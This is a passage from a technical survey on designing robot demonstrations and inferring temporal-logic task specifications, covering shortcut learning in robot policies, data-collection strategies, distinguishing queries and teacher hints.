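Six demonstrations are enough to show every pair of ten attributes in all four combinations (both present, only the first, only the second, and neither). The teacher leaves all ten attributes out of one demonstration and includes each attribute in a different set of three of the other five. There are exactly ten such sets. Any two of them share a demonstration, and each includes one that the other lacks. If fair coin flips decided which attributes to include in each demonstration, 29 demonstrations would give at least a 95% chance of showing every pair in all four combinations.

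The same design can include order by treating "the fork comes before the spoon" as another yes-or-no attribute, as long as the resulting orders don't contradict each other. This prevents the learner from concluding that the fork comes first only when the lamp is on.

A pairwise design can miss rules that involve three attributes. The four demonstrations in the table never show a large red mug with the lamp on, so a rule against that combination is still consistent with them. This matters only if the learner's formulas can express such a rule. The basic three-part template cannot express it unless the designer supplies a proposition for the whole combination, but a learner that searches all formulas up to a generous size can do so easily.

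These designs need few extra demonstrations as attributes are added, so a teacher can include attributes that may not matter. But someone still has to list them. If nobody lists the lamp and it is on in every recording, the rule G lamp will still fit the demonstrations, even with a full factorial design over everything else. Recording in several homes at different times of day can vary the lamp without anyone listing it, but only if the lighting differs between those recordings.

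## What do robot experiments show about diverse demonstrations?

Robotics laboratories already record demonstrations in many different places and pool the recordings. Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a public collection, contains more than a million of these recordings, but policies trained on it still rely on features of the scene that are irrelevant to the task. Most experiments on this problem measure how robots behave, not which formula a learner recovers. Their results apply to formulas only where this reliance is caused by a gap in the demonstrations and not by a property of neural networks.

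### How pooling creates correlations

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that three policies trained on OXE, when told to put a spoon on a towel, all went to pick up a coke instead. The spoon and coke tasks came from different OXE sub-datasets. Each laboratory has its own cameras, tables and tasks, so a policy can often infer the task from how the scene looks.

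OXE's sub-datasets have very little in common. Only 165 of its 182,158 tasks appear in more than one sub-dataset, and most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks. Correlations can also arise within a single laboratory. In one sub-dataset, the background changed at about the same times as the task because people were moving around.

Xing and colleagues measure such a correlation with normalized mutual information, which is 0 when two factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other. Suppose two equally large sub-datasets have no tasks or viewpoints in common, and the two factors vary independently within each. The measure is then

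4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints in both sub-datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

However, the fall comes entirely from the normalization. In both cases the viewpoint provides exactly one bit of information about the task, because it still identifies the recording's sub-dataset. More variety within each laboratory reduces the correlation but can't remove it unless the laboratories overlap.

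Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound on the measure that can't be right as stated, because it falls to zero once both sub-datasets contain all the same values. Suppose 99% of the objects handled in one home are mugs and the rest bowls, and 99% are red and the rest blue, independently of type. In another home, only 1% are mugs and 1% are red, again independently. Both homes contain the same objects and colours, so the bound is zero. But in the pooled recordings, *mug* and *red* agree 98% of the time, and the measure is 0.86. The homes need to overlap often, not just in a few cases.

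Their experiments in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, support the idea that overlap helps. With 200 demonstrations per task, they paired one set of object positions with one range of camera angles and another set with another range, then swapped the pairings at test time. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together took all three policies they tested from complete failure to some success.

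They also fine-tuned π0 on a real robot. π0 is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It learned from 20 recordings of moving a tissue bag, all from the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all from the right camera. Both bags were always on the table. For the tests, they swapped the cameras, and people scored each trial from 0 (the robot attempted the instructed task) to 1 (it clearly attempted the other one).

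| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same two bags, plus synthetic images from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object helped even though no recording showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. The policy apparently learned from this object that the camera doesn't matter, although some of the improvement may come from having more data. A strict formula learner with propositions for the cameras and objects would not draw this conclusion, because the rule "never move the tissue bag when the right camera is in use" would still fit every recording.

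### Changing one thing at test time

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's standard test repeats the training tasks with only slight shifts in object positions. A policy can therefore score well by replaying what it has learned. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one factor at a time to find out what policies rely on. The table shows success rates for two of the models.

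| Change at test time | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background texture | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% |

Further tests suggest that OpenVLA-OFT's modest drop under reworded instructions does not reflect good language understanding. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in a familiar scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

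Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour when they moved or removed objects. When they removed the salad dressing, a robot still closed its gripper where the bottle had been. Their most relevant test for temporal tasks combined two skills. The model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when told to do one and then the other. This combination is easy to write as a formula, F(bowl on stove and F stove on), and a planner can carry it out without a demonstration of the whole sequence.

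*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT over 21,350 simulated episodes and found that the policy followed the instruction in the part of LIBERO where a single scene has ten possible goals, but ignored it where the layout predicted the task. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that when the instructions were changed, robots' grasps clustered around both the requested object and the one from the training task.

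Newer models are more robust. One evaluated in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training. But *RageVLA* (2026) reports that strong LIBERO models collapse when objects move or the task changes. It addresses this by placing every object at a random position and orientation during training, so that an object's identity no longer predicts its location.

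These tests resemble the blue-mug test for a formula, but they don't show that a formula learner would make the same mistakes. Many of the cues these policies used, such as the camera angle, would never appear among the learner's propositions.

### Which combinations to record

Collecting robot demonstrations for every combination of factor values, a full factorial design, is often impractical. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, asked whether a policy could learn each factor's values separately and then handle new combinations. They compared several data collection strategies, illustrated here with three mug colours and three table heights.

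| Strategy | Combinations recorded | Combinations missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All nine | 0 |
| L: change one factor from a fixed starting point | Red-low, blue-low, green-low, red-middle, red-high | 4 |
| Stair: change one factor at a time and keep each change | Red-low, blue-low, blue-middle, green-middle, green-high | 4 |
| Diagonal: change everything together | Red-low, blue-middle, green-high | 6 |

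In simulation, with two factors of ten values each and 100 demonstrations, the L, Stair and Diagonal strategies performed nearly as well as Complete after 20 changes to the scene, while Complete needed 100. With five factors and 1,000 demonstrations, only Stair did substantially better than picking combinations at random.

Gao and colleagues then taught a real robot to put a fork in a container. They varied five factors, each with four values: fork type, fork position, container type, table height and table texture. The L strategy used ten demonstrations for each of 16 combinations. They tested the policy on new combinations of two factors.

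| Training data | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| 160 varied demonstrations plus BridgeData V2, an existing robot dataset | 59 of 90 |
| 160 varied demonstrations only | 28 of 90 |
| 160 demonstrations of one combination plus BridgeData V2 | 22 of 90 |

The policies combined new values less well when both factors affected the robot's movements. The best policy succeeded in only 2 of 9 trials that combined a new fork position with a new table height. In two new kitchens, the Stair policy succeeded in 31 of 40 trials when trained with the existing dataset and in none when trained without it. A policy trained with the existing dataset but with no variation in the new demonstrations succeeded once.

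The 90 test combinations are exactly the pairs of values that never appear together in L. A strict formula learner that considers rules against pairs, such as "never use the plastic fork at the high table", would therefore keep a false rule for each of them. The policy succeeded on 59 of the 90 because it could generalize beyond its data. If the formula learner considers only rules about single values, L is enough, because every value appears in it at least once.

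A pairwise design could remove all 90 rules with the same number of combinations, because 16 are enough to cover every pair of values for five factors with four values each. But it would take more work, because moving from one combination to the next means changing four factors, for a total of 60 changes compared with 15 for Stair.

### More homes or more recordings?

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compared adding demonstrations with new places and objects to adding more demonstrations in the same place. The study collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Its main tasks were pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, and it tested each policy on objects or in rooms that were not in its training demonstrations.

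The gap between a policy's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power of the number of training objects or environments. More demonstrations per object or environment helped at first, then made little difference. When each environment had its own object, performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 environments, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. The study therefore recommends 32 environments, each with a different object and 50 demonstrations. With data on that scale, average success rates on four tasks ranged from 85% to 92.5% in new environments with new objects. Four people collected the data for two of those tasks in an afternoon.

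The number of households matters for a formula learner for a simpler reason. Suppose 90% of households have only red mugs and the rest have only blue ones. The chance that all the recordings show red mugs is 43% with 8 households and 3% with 32, whether each household provides one demonstration or fifty.

The recommended design gives each environment its own object, so object and environment are perfectly correlated. This did no harm in the pouring experiment, probably because the task was the same everywhere, so the environment revealed little about what to do. Xing and colleagues found that correlation did do harm when it was between viewpoint and task. When they increased the number of viewpoints in a simulated dataset from two to ten, giving each of ten tasks its own viewpoint, one model's success on swapped pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. With two viewpoints, each shared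 by five tasks, the viewpoint provides one bit of information about the task, while with ten it provides about 3.3 bits, which is enough to identify the task exactly.

This result qualifies the advice to collect as much variety as possible. A new factor needs to vary independently of what the learner is supposed to attend to. The good average performance of Gao and colleagues' Diagonal strategy is harder to reconcile with this requirement, because some of its factor pairs included the object's position, which affects how the robot must move.

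### Changing the starting state

A teacher often can't control what happens during a demonstration but can control how it starts. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use this to find nuisance variables without the expert queries or trial runs that de Haan and colleagues needed. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose each starting state at random, from a distribution that could produce any state, and record the expert from there.
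2. Train a network to compress each image into a short list of numbers that describe separate features, such as an object's position or colour.
3. For each feature, look for a state variable that is statistically related both to the feature at the first step and to at least one of the expert's actions in the next H steps.
4. If there is no such variable, hide the feature and train the policy on what remains.

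The first step of a recording differs from later steps, which share a history that makes almost everything correlated. Choosing the starting state at random removes the one cause that the initial state and observations might otherwise share. The method can hide the brake light if it is unrelated to the randomly chosen positions of the car and pedestrians.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the method is conservative, meaning that with unlimited recordings it almost surely never hides a feature that influences the expert. The proof assumes that the causal relationships stay the same over time, that the expert responds within H steps and uses only information derived from the underlying state, and that some continuity conditions hold. They also prove that random starting states never make the method worse at finding nuisance features.

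Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and Reacher, where a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. Each image also showed the expert's previous action, as the colour of a square in CartPole and the position of a dot in Reacher. Over five training runs, policies trained with the method did substantially better than plain behavioural cloning in both environments. They did nearly as well as policies trained on images with the square or dot covered by hand, though a gap remained on Reacher. The researchers think this gap arose because the compression network had not fully separated the dot from the other features.

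In a temporal task, some recordings need to start at later stages, such as with the robot already holding the mug. If the robot always starts with an empty gripper, the position of the sink may not affect the first H actions, and the method could hide that position.

Changing the starting state can also help formula learners. A robot that starts between the window and the cupboard can fetch the mug without passing the window, which removes the window rule. For the dinner table, the teacher could put the spoon in place before the recording starts. If the propositions describe where the pieces are, the trace {spoon}, {spoon, fork} breaks the rule that the fork must come first, even if the demonstrator always prefers that order.

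Pfrommer and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this use. A demonstration that started with the smaller plate already on the table would also break the true rule that the large plate comes first, even though nobody chose to place the plates in the wrong order, so the teacher has to choose starting states that the task allows.

*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) studied training data in which irrelevant parts of the starting state had a correlation of 0.9 with the goal. This correlation was absent in the tests. A new training penalty reduced the error from 7.0 to 3.2 for a simple network trained on 400 demonstrations, and from 5.2 to 2.7 for a diffusion policy trained on 300. All the other penalties in the comparison did worse than plain cloning, so a general-purpose penalty is not a reliable substitute for varied starting states.

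### Editing the recordings

When new recordings are impractical, software can edit existing ones. Xing and colleagues recorded a robot putting a banana or a watermelon on a plate. They always filmed the banana from the left camera with a yellow tablecloth, and the watermelon from the right camera without one. Their program cut the objects out of the images, filled in the background and pasted each object into the other's scenes. The average shortcut score on the real robot fell from 0.8 to about 0.25.

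An edit is safe only if the demonstrated movements would still be correct in the edited scene. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) makes this condition explicit. Its edits change appearance, lighting, nearby objects or the surface under the target, but preserve the task state, the definition of success and the validity of the expert's action. Replacing a banana with a watermelon can make the expert's action invalid, because a grip that works on a banana may not work on a watermelon.

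The condition is just as important for formulas. Recolouring a red mug blue and keeping the label "correct" produces a separating demonstration, so a strict learner will drop any rule that requires red. But if the blue mug is cracked and the household never uses it, the demonstrator would have rejected the edited trip, and the learner has lost a useful clue about which mug to avoid. The edited recording encodes the editor's belief that colour doesn't matter, much as a constraint forbidding *red* would, and adds no new evidence about what the demonstrator wants.

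Varying the timing requires the same care. *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (2026) studies two-armed robots that learn the demonstrated schedule as though it were part of the task. Its method trains them on a wider range of permitted timings. In some of the study's eight tasks the arms are independent, in others they must not occupy the same space at once, and in others one arm must finish before the other starts. Only the last kind needs an ordering rule, so anyone varying the timing has to know which kind of task it is.

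Another approach is to change the training method instead of the data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trains a policy's internal representation to predict what happens next while suppressing irrelevant visual factors, though someone still has to decide which factors are irrelevant. It reports the highest average success under LIBERO-Plus's visual changes among methods with the same inputs.

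### When variety hurts

More demonstrations can make a policy worse even if they all succeed. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) cites evidence that collecting more can add redundant recordings and behaviour that lowers performance. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) gives examples. When an operator wobbles while searching for a grip, the policy learns to hesitate. Or the operator may close the gripper after looking from the side, but the dataset contains only a blocked view from the front, so the policy can't learn why the gripper closed.

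Its advice is to make demonstrations complete, efficient and consistent, but consistency can mislead a formula learner. Wobbles usually disappear when the labelling function turns a recording into a trace, so they do little harm unless they make a proposition switch on and off. A consistent order of subtasks can do more damage. If a laboratory tells every operator to put the fork down first, the recordings may be easier to imitate, but they will all fit the false fork rule.

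Varying the wrong factor also leaves the original correlation in place. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, policies trained on data that varied only one factor did poorly on most pairs of factors. Xing and colleagues found that showing more object positions did not reduce the viewpoint shortcut in a policy that received no instructions.

Removing demonstrations can help, but only if they are the right ones. In the bookshelf experiment from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, the problem was a correlation between the background colour and the direction of the pull. A method that compared failed states with successful ones appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead, because the book was present in them. A method that traced failures back to individual demonstrations identified the horizontal pulls recorded against a white background.

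### From success rates to formulas

All these robot studies score behaviour, so none of them measures how many false clauses a better set of demonstrations removes. The closest measurements come from work on specification inference. Shah and colleagues found that extra ordering constraints diminished as they added simulated demonstrations, but they didn't design the demonstrations to break particular constraints. Chou and colleagues deliberately changed a building's layout and examined the inferred formula, which then included an ordering constraint that the first layout had hidden. However, they used only two demonstrations, and the change recovered a missing rule rather than removing a false one.

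## How can a suspect proposition be found and tested?

Anyone who doubts a learned formula can start with a few quick checks against the demonstrations that produced it. These show which propositions and clauses the data support poorly, but deciding what the task requires usually takes a teacher.

### Listing the rival propositions

The simplest check is to replace one proposition in the formula at a time with each of the others and see whether the demonstrations still satisfy the result. F(mug and F sink) mentions two propositions, and the kitchen has three alternatives for each, so there are six formulas to try. The two original demonstrations satisfy all of them except F(mug and F window), which fails because the robot never goes back to the window after picking up the mug. A formula with k mentions of propositions, drawn from a list of n, needs k × (n − 1) checks. Eight mentions and 20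 propositions need 152 checks, which is little work for a computer.

Some of the remaining formulas are easy to dismiss. For instance, F(mug and F mug) only means that the robot holds a mug at some point. To see which alternatives are more serious, one can count how often each pair of propositions is true together over the ten recorded steps.

| Pair | Both true | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
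|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mug*, *red* | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| *mug*, *sink* | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| *mug*, *window* | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The two zeros in the first row mean that *mug* and *red* are true at exactly the same times in these recordings, so no formula can separate them on this data. A single zero in the middle columns would mean that one proposition implies the other. The zero in the last row means that the robot never held a mug at the window, so a learner could add a rule forbidding it.

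### Counting the demonstrations that tested a clause

A clause can hold in every demonstration even if none of them tested it. For example, the clause G(spill → F wipe) requires the robot to wipe up after any spill. If nothing ever spilled, every demonstration satisfies this clause, but also the opposite one, that the robot must never wipe up after a spill. Verification engineers call this vacuity. One can detect it by replacing the part after the arrow with "false". If the demonstrations satisfy G(spill → false), no spill occurred, and they provide no evidence about wiping after spills.

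Only demonstrations that contain both events can test an ordering clause such as the fork rule. For G(not wet), the trace alone isn't enough, because a robot that steers around a puddle and a robot in a dry kitchen can produce the same trace. Someone has to know whether there was a puddle to avoid.

Log miners, programs that look for rules in software logs, often use two measures called support and confidence. Definitions vary, but here support is the number of cases that tested the rule, and confidence is the share of those cases in which it held. Four of the 71 dinner-table demonstrations broke the rule that the fork comes before the spoon. If only ten of the tables had both pieces, the rule would have a support of 10 and a confidence of 6/10, or 60%. Counting all 71 tables would give a misleading confidence of 94%.

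The choice of what to count as a case also matters, and counting mugs or demonstrations is safer than counting frames. A camera that records 30 frames per second while a robot holds one red mug for ten seconds produces 300 frames in which *mug* and *red* agree, but all of them show the same mug.

### Could it be a coincidence?

A chance test calculates how often a regularity at least this strong would appear if the task did not require it. With the ten imagined tables, people who chose the order by flipping a coin would put the fork first at least six times with probability 386/1,024, or 38%, so this regularity is weak evidence for a rule. If the fork had come first at all ten tables, the probability would be about 0.1%.

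The threshold has to become stricter as the number of possible rules grows. Twenty propositions allow 380 rules of the form "a before b". Suppose none of them is real, each order is a coin flip, and every demonstration contains all 20 events. Any given rule then has less than a 1% chance of holding in all of seven demonstrations, but about three of the 380 would do so by luck. It takes 13 demonstrations to bring the expected number of such rules below 0.05.

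Even a perfect chance test can show only that a regularity is reliable in this household, not that the demonstrator wants it. The test can detect accidents, but there is a physical reason the cupboard beeps after its door opens, and the mugs are red because someone bought red ones. Both regularities would pass any test of coincidence, with high support and 100% confidence.

### Why a good test score is little comfort

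Held-out accuracy has the same weakness because its guarantee covers only traces from the same source as the tests. Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* gives a standard bound. If P random tests all agree with a formula, then with 95% confidence the formula misjudges at most ln(20)/P of the traces from that source. For 60 tests, that is 5%.

Tests from the same source can miss wrong formulas. In simulated environments, 300 tests generated from random actions caught all 15 wrong formulas in a world with a locked door, 6 of 105 in an office world, and none of 15 in a taxi world. The missed formulas misjudged at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs. A 95% chance of catching a formula with a 0.2% error rate would require about 1,500 tests. No number of tests from the same kitchen can distinguish *red* from *mug*.

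### Asking about a trace on which two formulas disagree

Instead of waiting for a revealing trace to turn up, a learner can construct one. In Roy and Huang's method, the teacher mainly has to judge whether particular runs are acceptable:

1. Ask the teacher to label some starting traces as acceptable or unacceptable. The main experiments used ten.
2. Generate every formula up to a chosen size and depth of nesting, and keep those that agree with the labels.
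3. Take one of the smallest as the current hypothesis and another as its rival, then search for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects.
4. If there is no such trace, the two formulas mean the same thing, so drop the rival without asking anything. Otherwise, ask the teacher about the trace. Either answer eliminates one of the two, and the learner also drops every other formula that disagrees with the answer.
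5. Continue until no remaining formula differs in meaning from the hypothesis.

The search in step 3 tries short traces first. For longer traces, it tracks what each formula still requires after each step. For example, once the robot has held a blue mug, F(mug and F sink) requires only a visit to the sink, while F(red and F sink) still requires both a red object and a visit to the sink.

In the paper's example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery and must not pick up anything else in between. At one point, the learner's hypothesis lacks the second requirement. The learner queries the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver" and corrects the formula when the trace is rejected.

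The experiments covered 36 target formulas. Twenty could be tested on any sequence of events (free traces), and the other 16 belonged to simulated environments that allowed only feasible traces. When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found a correct formula in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 labels for free traces and 12.5 in the environments, which the paper reports as 6.2 and 2.5 queries beyond the starting ten. The 2.5 is probably too low, because some environment runs used only five labels in total. The count seems to merge repeated starting traces, so subtracting ten hides some of the later queries.

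Stopping the search early makes the learner less reliable. A version that stopped once the three top-ranked rivals yielded no question found the right formula in only 40 to 64 of 80 environment runs, depending on how it ranked the rivals. The top three were often rewordings of the hypothesis, and genuine alternatives ranked lower.

Formula size is the main practical constraint. The learner generated up to 5.1 million formulas for the largest targets. In one run, raising the size limit by one step produced 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. The experiments also set the limit just above the size of the true formula, a size that a real user wouldn't know.

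### Red against mug

Four formulas fit the original kitchen recordings and differ only in what the robot has to hold before it goes to the sink. Two questions are enough to tell all four apart, one about a blue mug at the sink and one about a red bowl there.

| Is {mug, sink} acceptable? | Is {red, sink} acceptable? | Formula that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | F(mug and F sink) |
| No | Yes | F(red and F sink) |
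| No | No | F(mug and red and F sink) |
| Yes | Yes | F((mug or red) and F sink) |

Each trace has a single step because the search favors short traces, so the teacher has to judge a robot that is already at the sink with the object in its gripper. A trace of a longer trip might be easier for a person to judge and would separate the formulas just as well.

The second question shows an advantage of asking a teacher over collecting new demonstrations. A demonstrator has no reason to record taking a red bowl to the sink, because that is the wrong task, but a teacher can quickly reject it.

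If the household has no blue mug and no red bowl, the outcome depends on which traces the learner may ask about. If it may ask about any trace, it can describe a hypothetical blue mug, and the teacher can still answer. If it may ask only about feasible traces, and its model of the kitchen contains only red mugs and no other red objects, it finds no trace that separates the four formulas, so it treats them as equivalent and returns whichever one it reached first. Roy and Huang prove that this result is correct for the modelled environment, but the guarantee no longer holds if a blue mug is added to the kitchen.

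If only one of the two objects is available, half of the uncertainty remains. With a red bowl but no blue mug, the teacher's "no" leaves both F(mug and F sink) and F(mug and red and F sink). With a blue mug but no red bowl, the "yes" leaves F(mug and F sink) and F((mug or red) and F sink). A cautious system could store both remaining formulas and ask its question when *mug* and *red* first differ. To do so, it needs a mug detector that recognises a blue mug, and a detector trained in the same kitchen may not.

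### Hints, and how they go wrong

A label shows that a trace is wrong but not why. Roy and Huang therefore let the learner query for hints at two levels. The first hint gives the kind of problem, such as a missing event, a wrong order or an unfinished task. The second gives the requirement itself, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", which then has to be translated into a formula.

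The learner can use a hint to decide which rivals to examine first, or to restrict its search to formulas that match the hint. Restricting the search saves more questions but is riskier. The table shows how hints about the type of problem affected the version that compares all rivals.

| Hint and use | Average labels, free traces | Correct runs, free traces | Average labels, environments | Correct runs, environments |
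|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 16.2 | 100 of 100 | 12.5 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct hint, used for ranking | 16.0 | 100 of 100 | 12.4 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct hint, used to restrict | 14.6 | 100 of 100 | 10.5 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong hint, used for ranking | 15.7 | 100 of 100 | 12.6 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong hint, used to restrict | 13.7 | 74 of 100 | 8.8 | 43 of 80 |

Correct hints reduce the number of labels needed by at most 16%, or about two questions per task, but a wrong hint can lead to a wrong answer. When hints stated a false requirement, the number of correct runs on free traces fell to 58 of 100.

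A teacher could easily give a wrong hint in the kitchen. People often use colour to point things out, so someone might say "it has to pick up the red one", meaning the mug. Translated literally, this becomes F red. The learner then searches only among formulas that reject every short trace without a red object. All of these formulas reject a short trip with a blue mug, so the learner has no reason to ask about one. It widens the search only if none of these formulas fits the labels, but many of them do when the starting traces all come from this kitchen.

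### Explaining the task in words

An explanation can also come with the demonstrations from the start. Gupta and colleagues' tool, Janaka, gives the traces and a written explanation to a language model, which proposes several formulas. Janaka scores each by how well it fits the traces. If none scores well enough, it removes random parts of the best few and uses a constraint solver to fill the gaps with something that fits better.

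In one example, which uses a web app's logs, the designer explains that a user who logs in stays logged in until they log out or the session expires. The language model correctly groups logging out with expiry but wrongly uses "eventually" instead of "always". Janaka keeps that grouping and corrects the operator. In 12 of 17 case studies, Janaka produced better formulas than the language model alone. Giving the model the traces as well as the explanation improved its answers in ten cases and made no difference in three. The experiments used ChatGPT-4.0, and newer models may translate explanations more reliably.

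Gupta and colleagues assume that the explanation already names the relevant propositions. Only this assumption separates *mug* from *red*, because Janaka's scores depend only on which propositions are true at each step, and swapping two that are true at the same steps leaves the score unchanged. If the user writes "take a mug to the sink", the language model will probably use *mug*. But if the repair step then cuts out that part of the formula, it can put *red* in its place, since both fit equally well. A narration such as "first I go past the window, then I get a mug" could make matters worse, because it describes what happened in the same words as a requirement.

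In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy let the user add rules after the robot has learned a movement. A neural network learns to reproduce the demonstration, and its training penalises both distance from the demonstrated path and violations of the user's LTL rules. In one task, a PR-2 robot had to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The demonstrators often tipped the cup too early because they couldn't see it well from a distance, so they added the rule "Don't tip the cup until you are close to the container". The measured violation fell from 0.0833 to 0.0038, while the distance from the demonstration rose from 0.0033 to 0.0293. The robot satisfied the rule partly by moving the cup to the container sooner, which preserved more of the original tipping motion.

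Added rules work well for requirements that the demonstrations failed to show. They can't repair a formula that is too strict, because joining another clause with "and" never makes a formula accept more traces. For example, adding F mug to F(red and F sink) still leaves the blue mug unacceptable. A user also can't write "the window doesn't matter" as an LTL rule, because irrelevance is a property of the whole set of acceptable traces. G(not window) would forbid the window. The user has to delete a clause or tell the learner to leave a proposition out.

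Asking directly whether a proposition matters can rule out more formulas than a label can. Two answers, "colour doesn't matter" and "the window doesn't matter", would remove 872 of the 880 template formulas that fit the two kitchen demonstrations. A formula learner already has a list of propositions to ask about.

### Pointing at what matters

Robots that learn from images may have no list of propositions. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) have people indicate the relevant objects while they demonstrate. In their example, a cup always stands beside a bowl, so the robot can't tell whether to go to the cup or to a place next to the bowl.

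They use a linear model to show why more recordings don't help. If the bowl is always 10 centimetres to the left of the cup, a robot can find the cup by looking at it, by looking 10 centimetres to the right of the bowl, or by averaging the two. All three methods are perfect on every recording. If someone moves the bowl to 40 centimetres to the left of the cup, a robot that averages the two misses the cup by 15 centimetres, and one that uses only the bowl misses by 30.

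In one system, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the important objects and describes the task aloud while demonstrating it. Software blacks out everything in the images except the marked or mentioned objects, and the robot learns from what remains. Part of the robot's internal representation must also match the markers' positions. A second network then learns to extract the same information from the full images, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor speech.

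Dai and colleagues tested this on four real tasks in which a distracting object accompanied the target during training and moved independently in the tests. In one task's demonstrations, a yellow cup always stood behind the button that the robot had to press. With 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, their method succeeded more often than both alternatives on every task. One alternative received images with the target already picked out, but succeeded less than 15% of the time. The researchers think the full image, which it also received, still distracted it, and that its object detector often failed while the robot was moving. The tests often placed the target in new positions too, so the results reflect both resistance to the distractor and ordinary generalisation.

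They also ran a study with ten people, who taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each person had five minutes per method.

| | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations with markers and speech |
|---|---|---|
| Average demonstrations in five minutes | About 11 | About 9 |
| Demonstrations used for training, pooled across people | 15 | 13 |
| Success rate | About 40% | Above 77% |

Pointing out the relevant objects took the place of about two demonstrations per person, and it clearly helped more than those demonstrations would have. The participants rated the process as intuitive, though eight of the ten had interacted with robots before. Each success rate comes from nine test arrangements, repeated for each of three training runs.

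Markers are better at separating the cup from the bowl than *mug* from *red*. A marker picks out a whole object, so blacking out the kitchen around a red mug leaves both its colour and its shape visible. The spoken word "cup" could in principle separate shape from colour, but this system uses speech only to find the object in the image.

### Using gaze

Looking at something takes less effort than marking it. *GABRIL* describes a method that records where a demonstrator looks and trains the robot's vision network to be most active in the same places. Because people remember what they have just seen and look ahead to what they will need, the method pairs each training image with gaze from nearby moments as well as the current one. The trained policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

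The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. They used both the ordinary games and versions that display the player's previous action on the screen, a misleading cue that de Haan and colleagues had used before. The table shows the average improvement in score over plain behavioural cloning.

| Method | Ordinary games | Games that display the previous action |
|---|---|---|
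| OREO, which hides random objects during training and uses no gaze | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD, an earlier method that uses gaze | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| The new gaze method | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| The new gaze method combined with GMD | 22.7% | 32.7% |

On the ordinary games, the new method did no better on average than hiding objects at random. It did better when the screen contained a misleading signal, which suggests that gaze helps specifically with causal confusion. The benefit varied widely between games. In Seaquest, gaze more than recovered the performance lost to the displayed action. In DemonAttack, it recovered about 37% of the loss, and in RoadRunner it made no real difference.

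The method improved on plain cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones in simulated driving, with 200 demonstrations over ten tasks. Tests on two Atari games suggest that it can work reasonably well when only 20% of the recordings include gaze, so a teacher need not use an eye tracker for every demonstration.

The method's theory assumes that misleading features don't affect where people look. The researchers acknowledge that experts sometimes get distracted, and they discarded recordings in which that happened. They also say the method isn't designed for the copycat problem, where the confusion is spread over time. Their participants sat in front of a screen, and recording gaze is harder when someone is walking around a kitchen. Even perfect gaze data would show only that the person looked at the red mug, not whether its colour or its shape mattered.

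### What a teacher's mistake costs

The teacher in Roy and Huang's experiments was a program that never made a mistake. A person will occasionally give a wrong label, and one is enough to eliminate the true formula, because the learner never restores a rejected formula. If each label has a 2% chance of being wrong, 16 labels have a 28% chance of containing at least one error. Asking every question three times and taking the majority would reduce this to about 2%, but only if the errors are independent, which they are not when the teacher misunderstands the question.

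Dai and colleagues warn that people pointing out objects may forget an important one or mention an irrelevant one. If the teacher mentions the bowl by mistake, it stays in the images and the original confusion can return. Forgetting the coffee machine is worse, because the software blacks it out and the robot loses information it needs for the task. When in doubt, it is therefore safer to mark an extra object and check later whether the robot depends on it.
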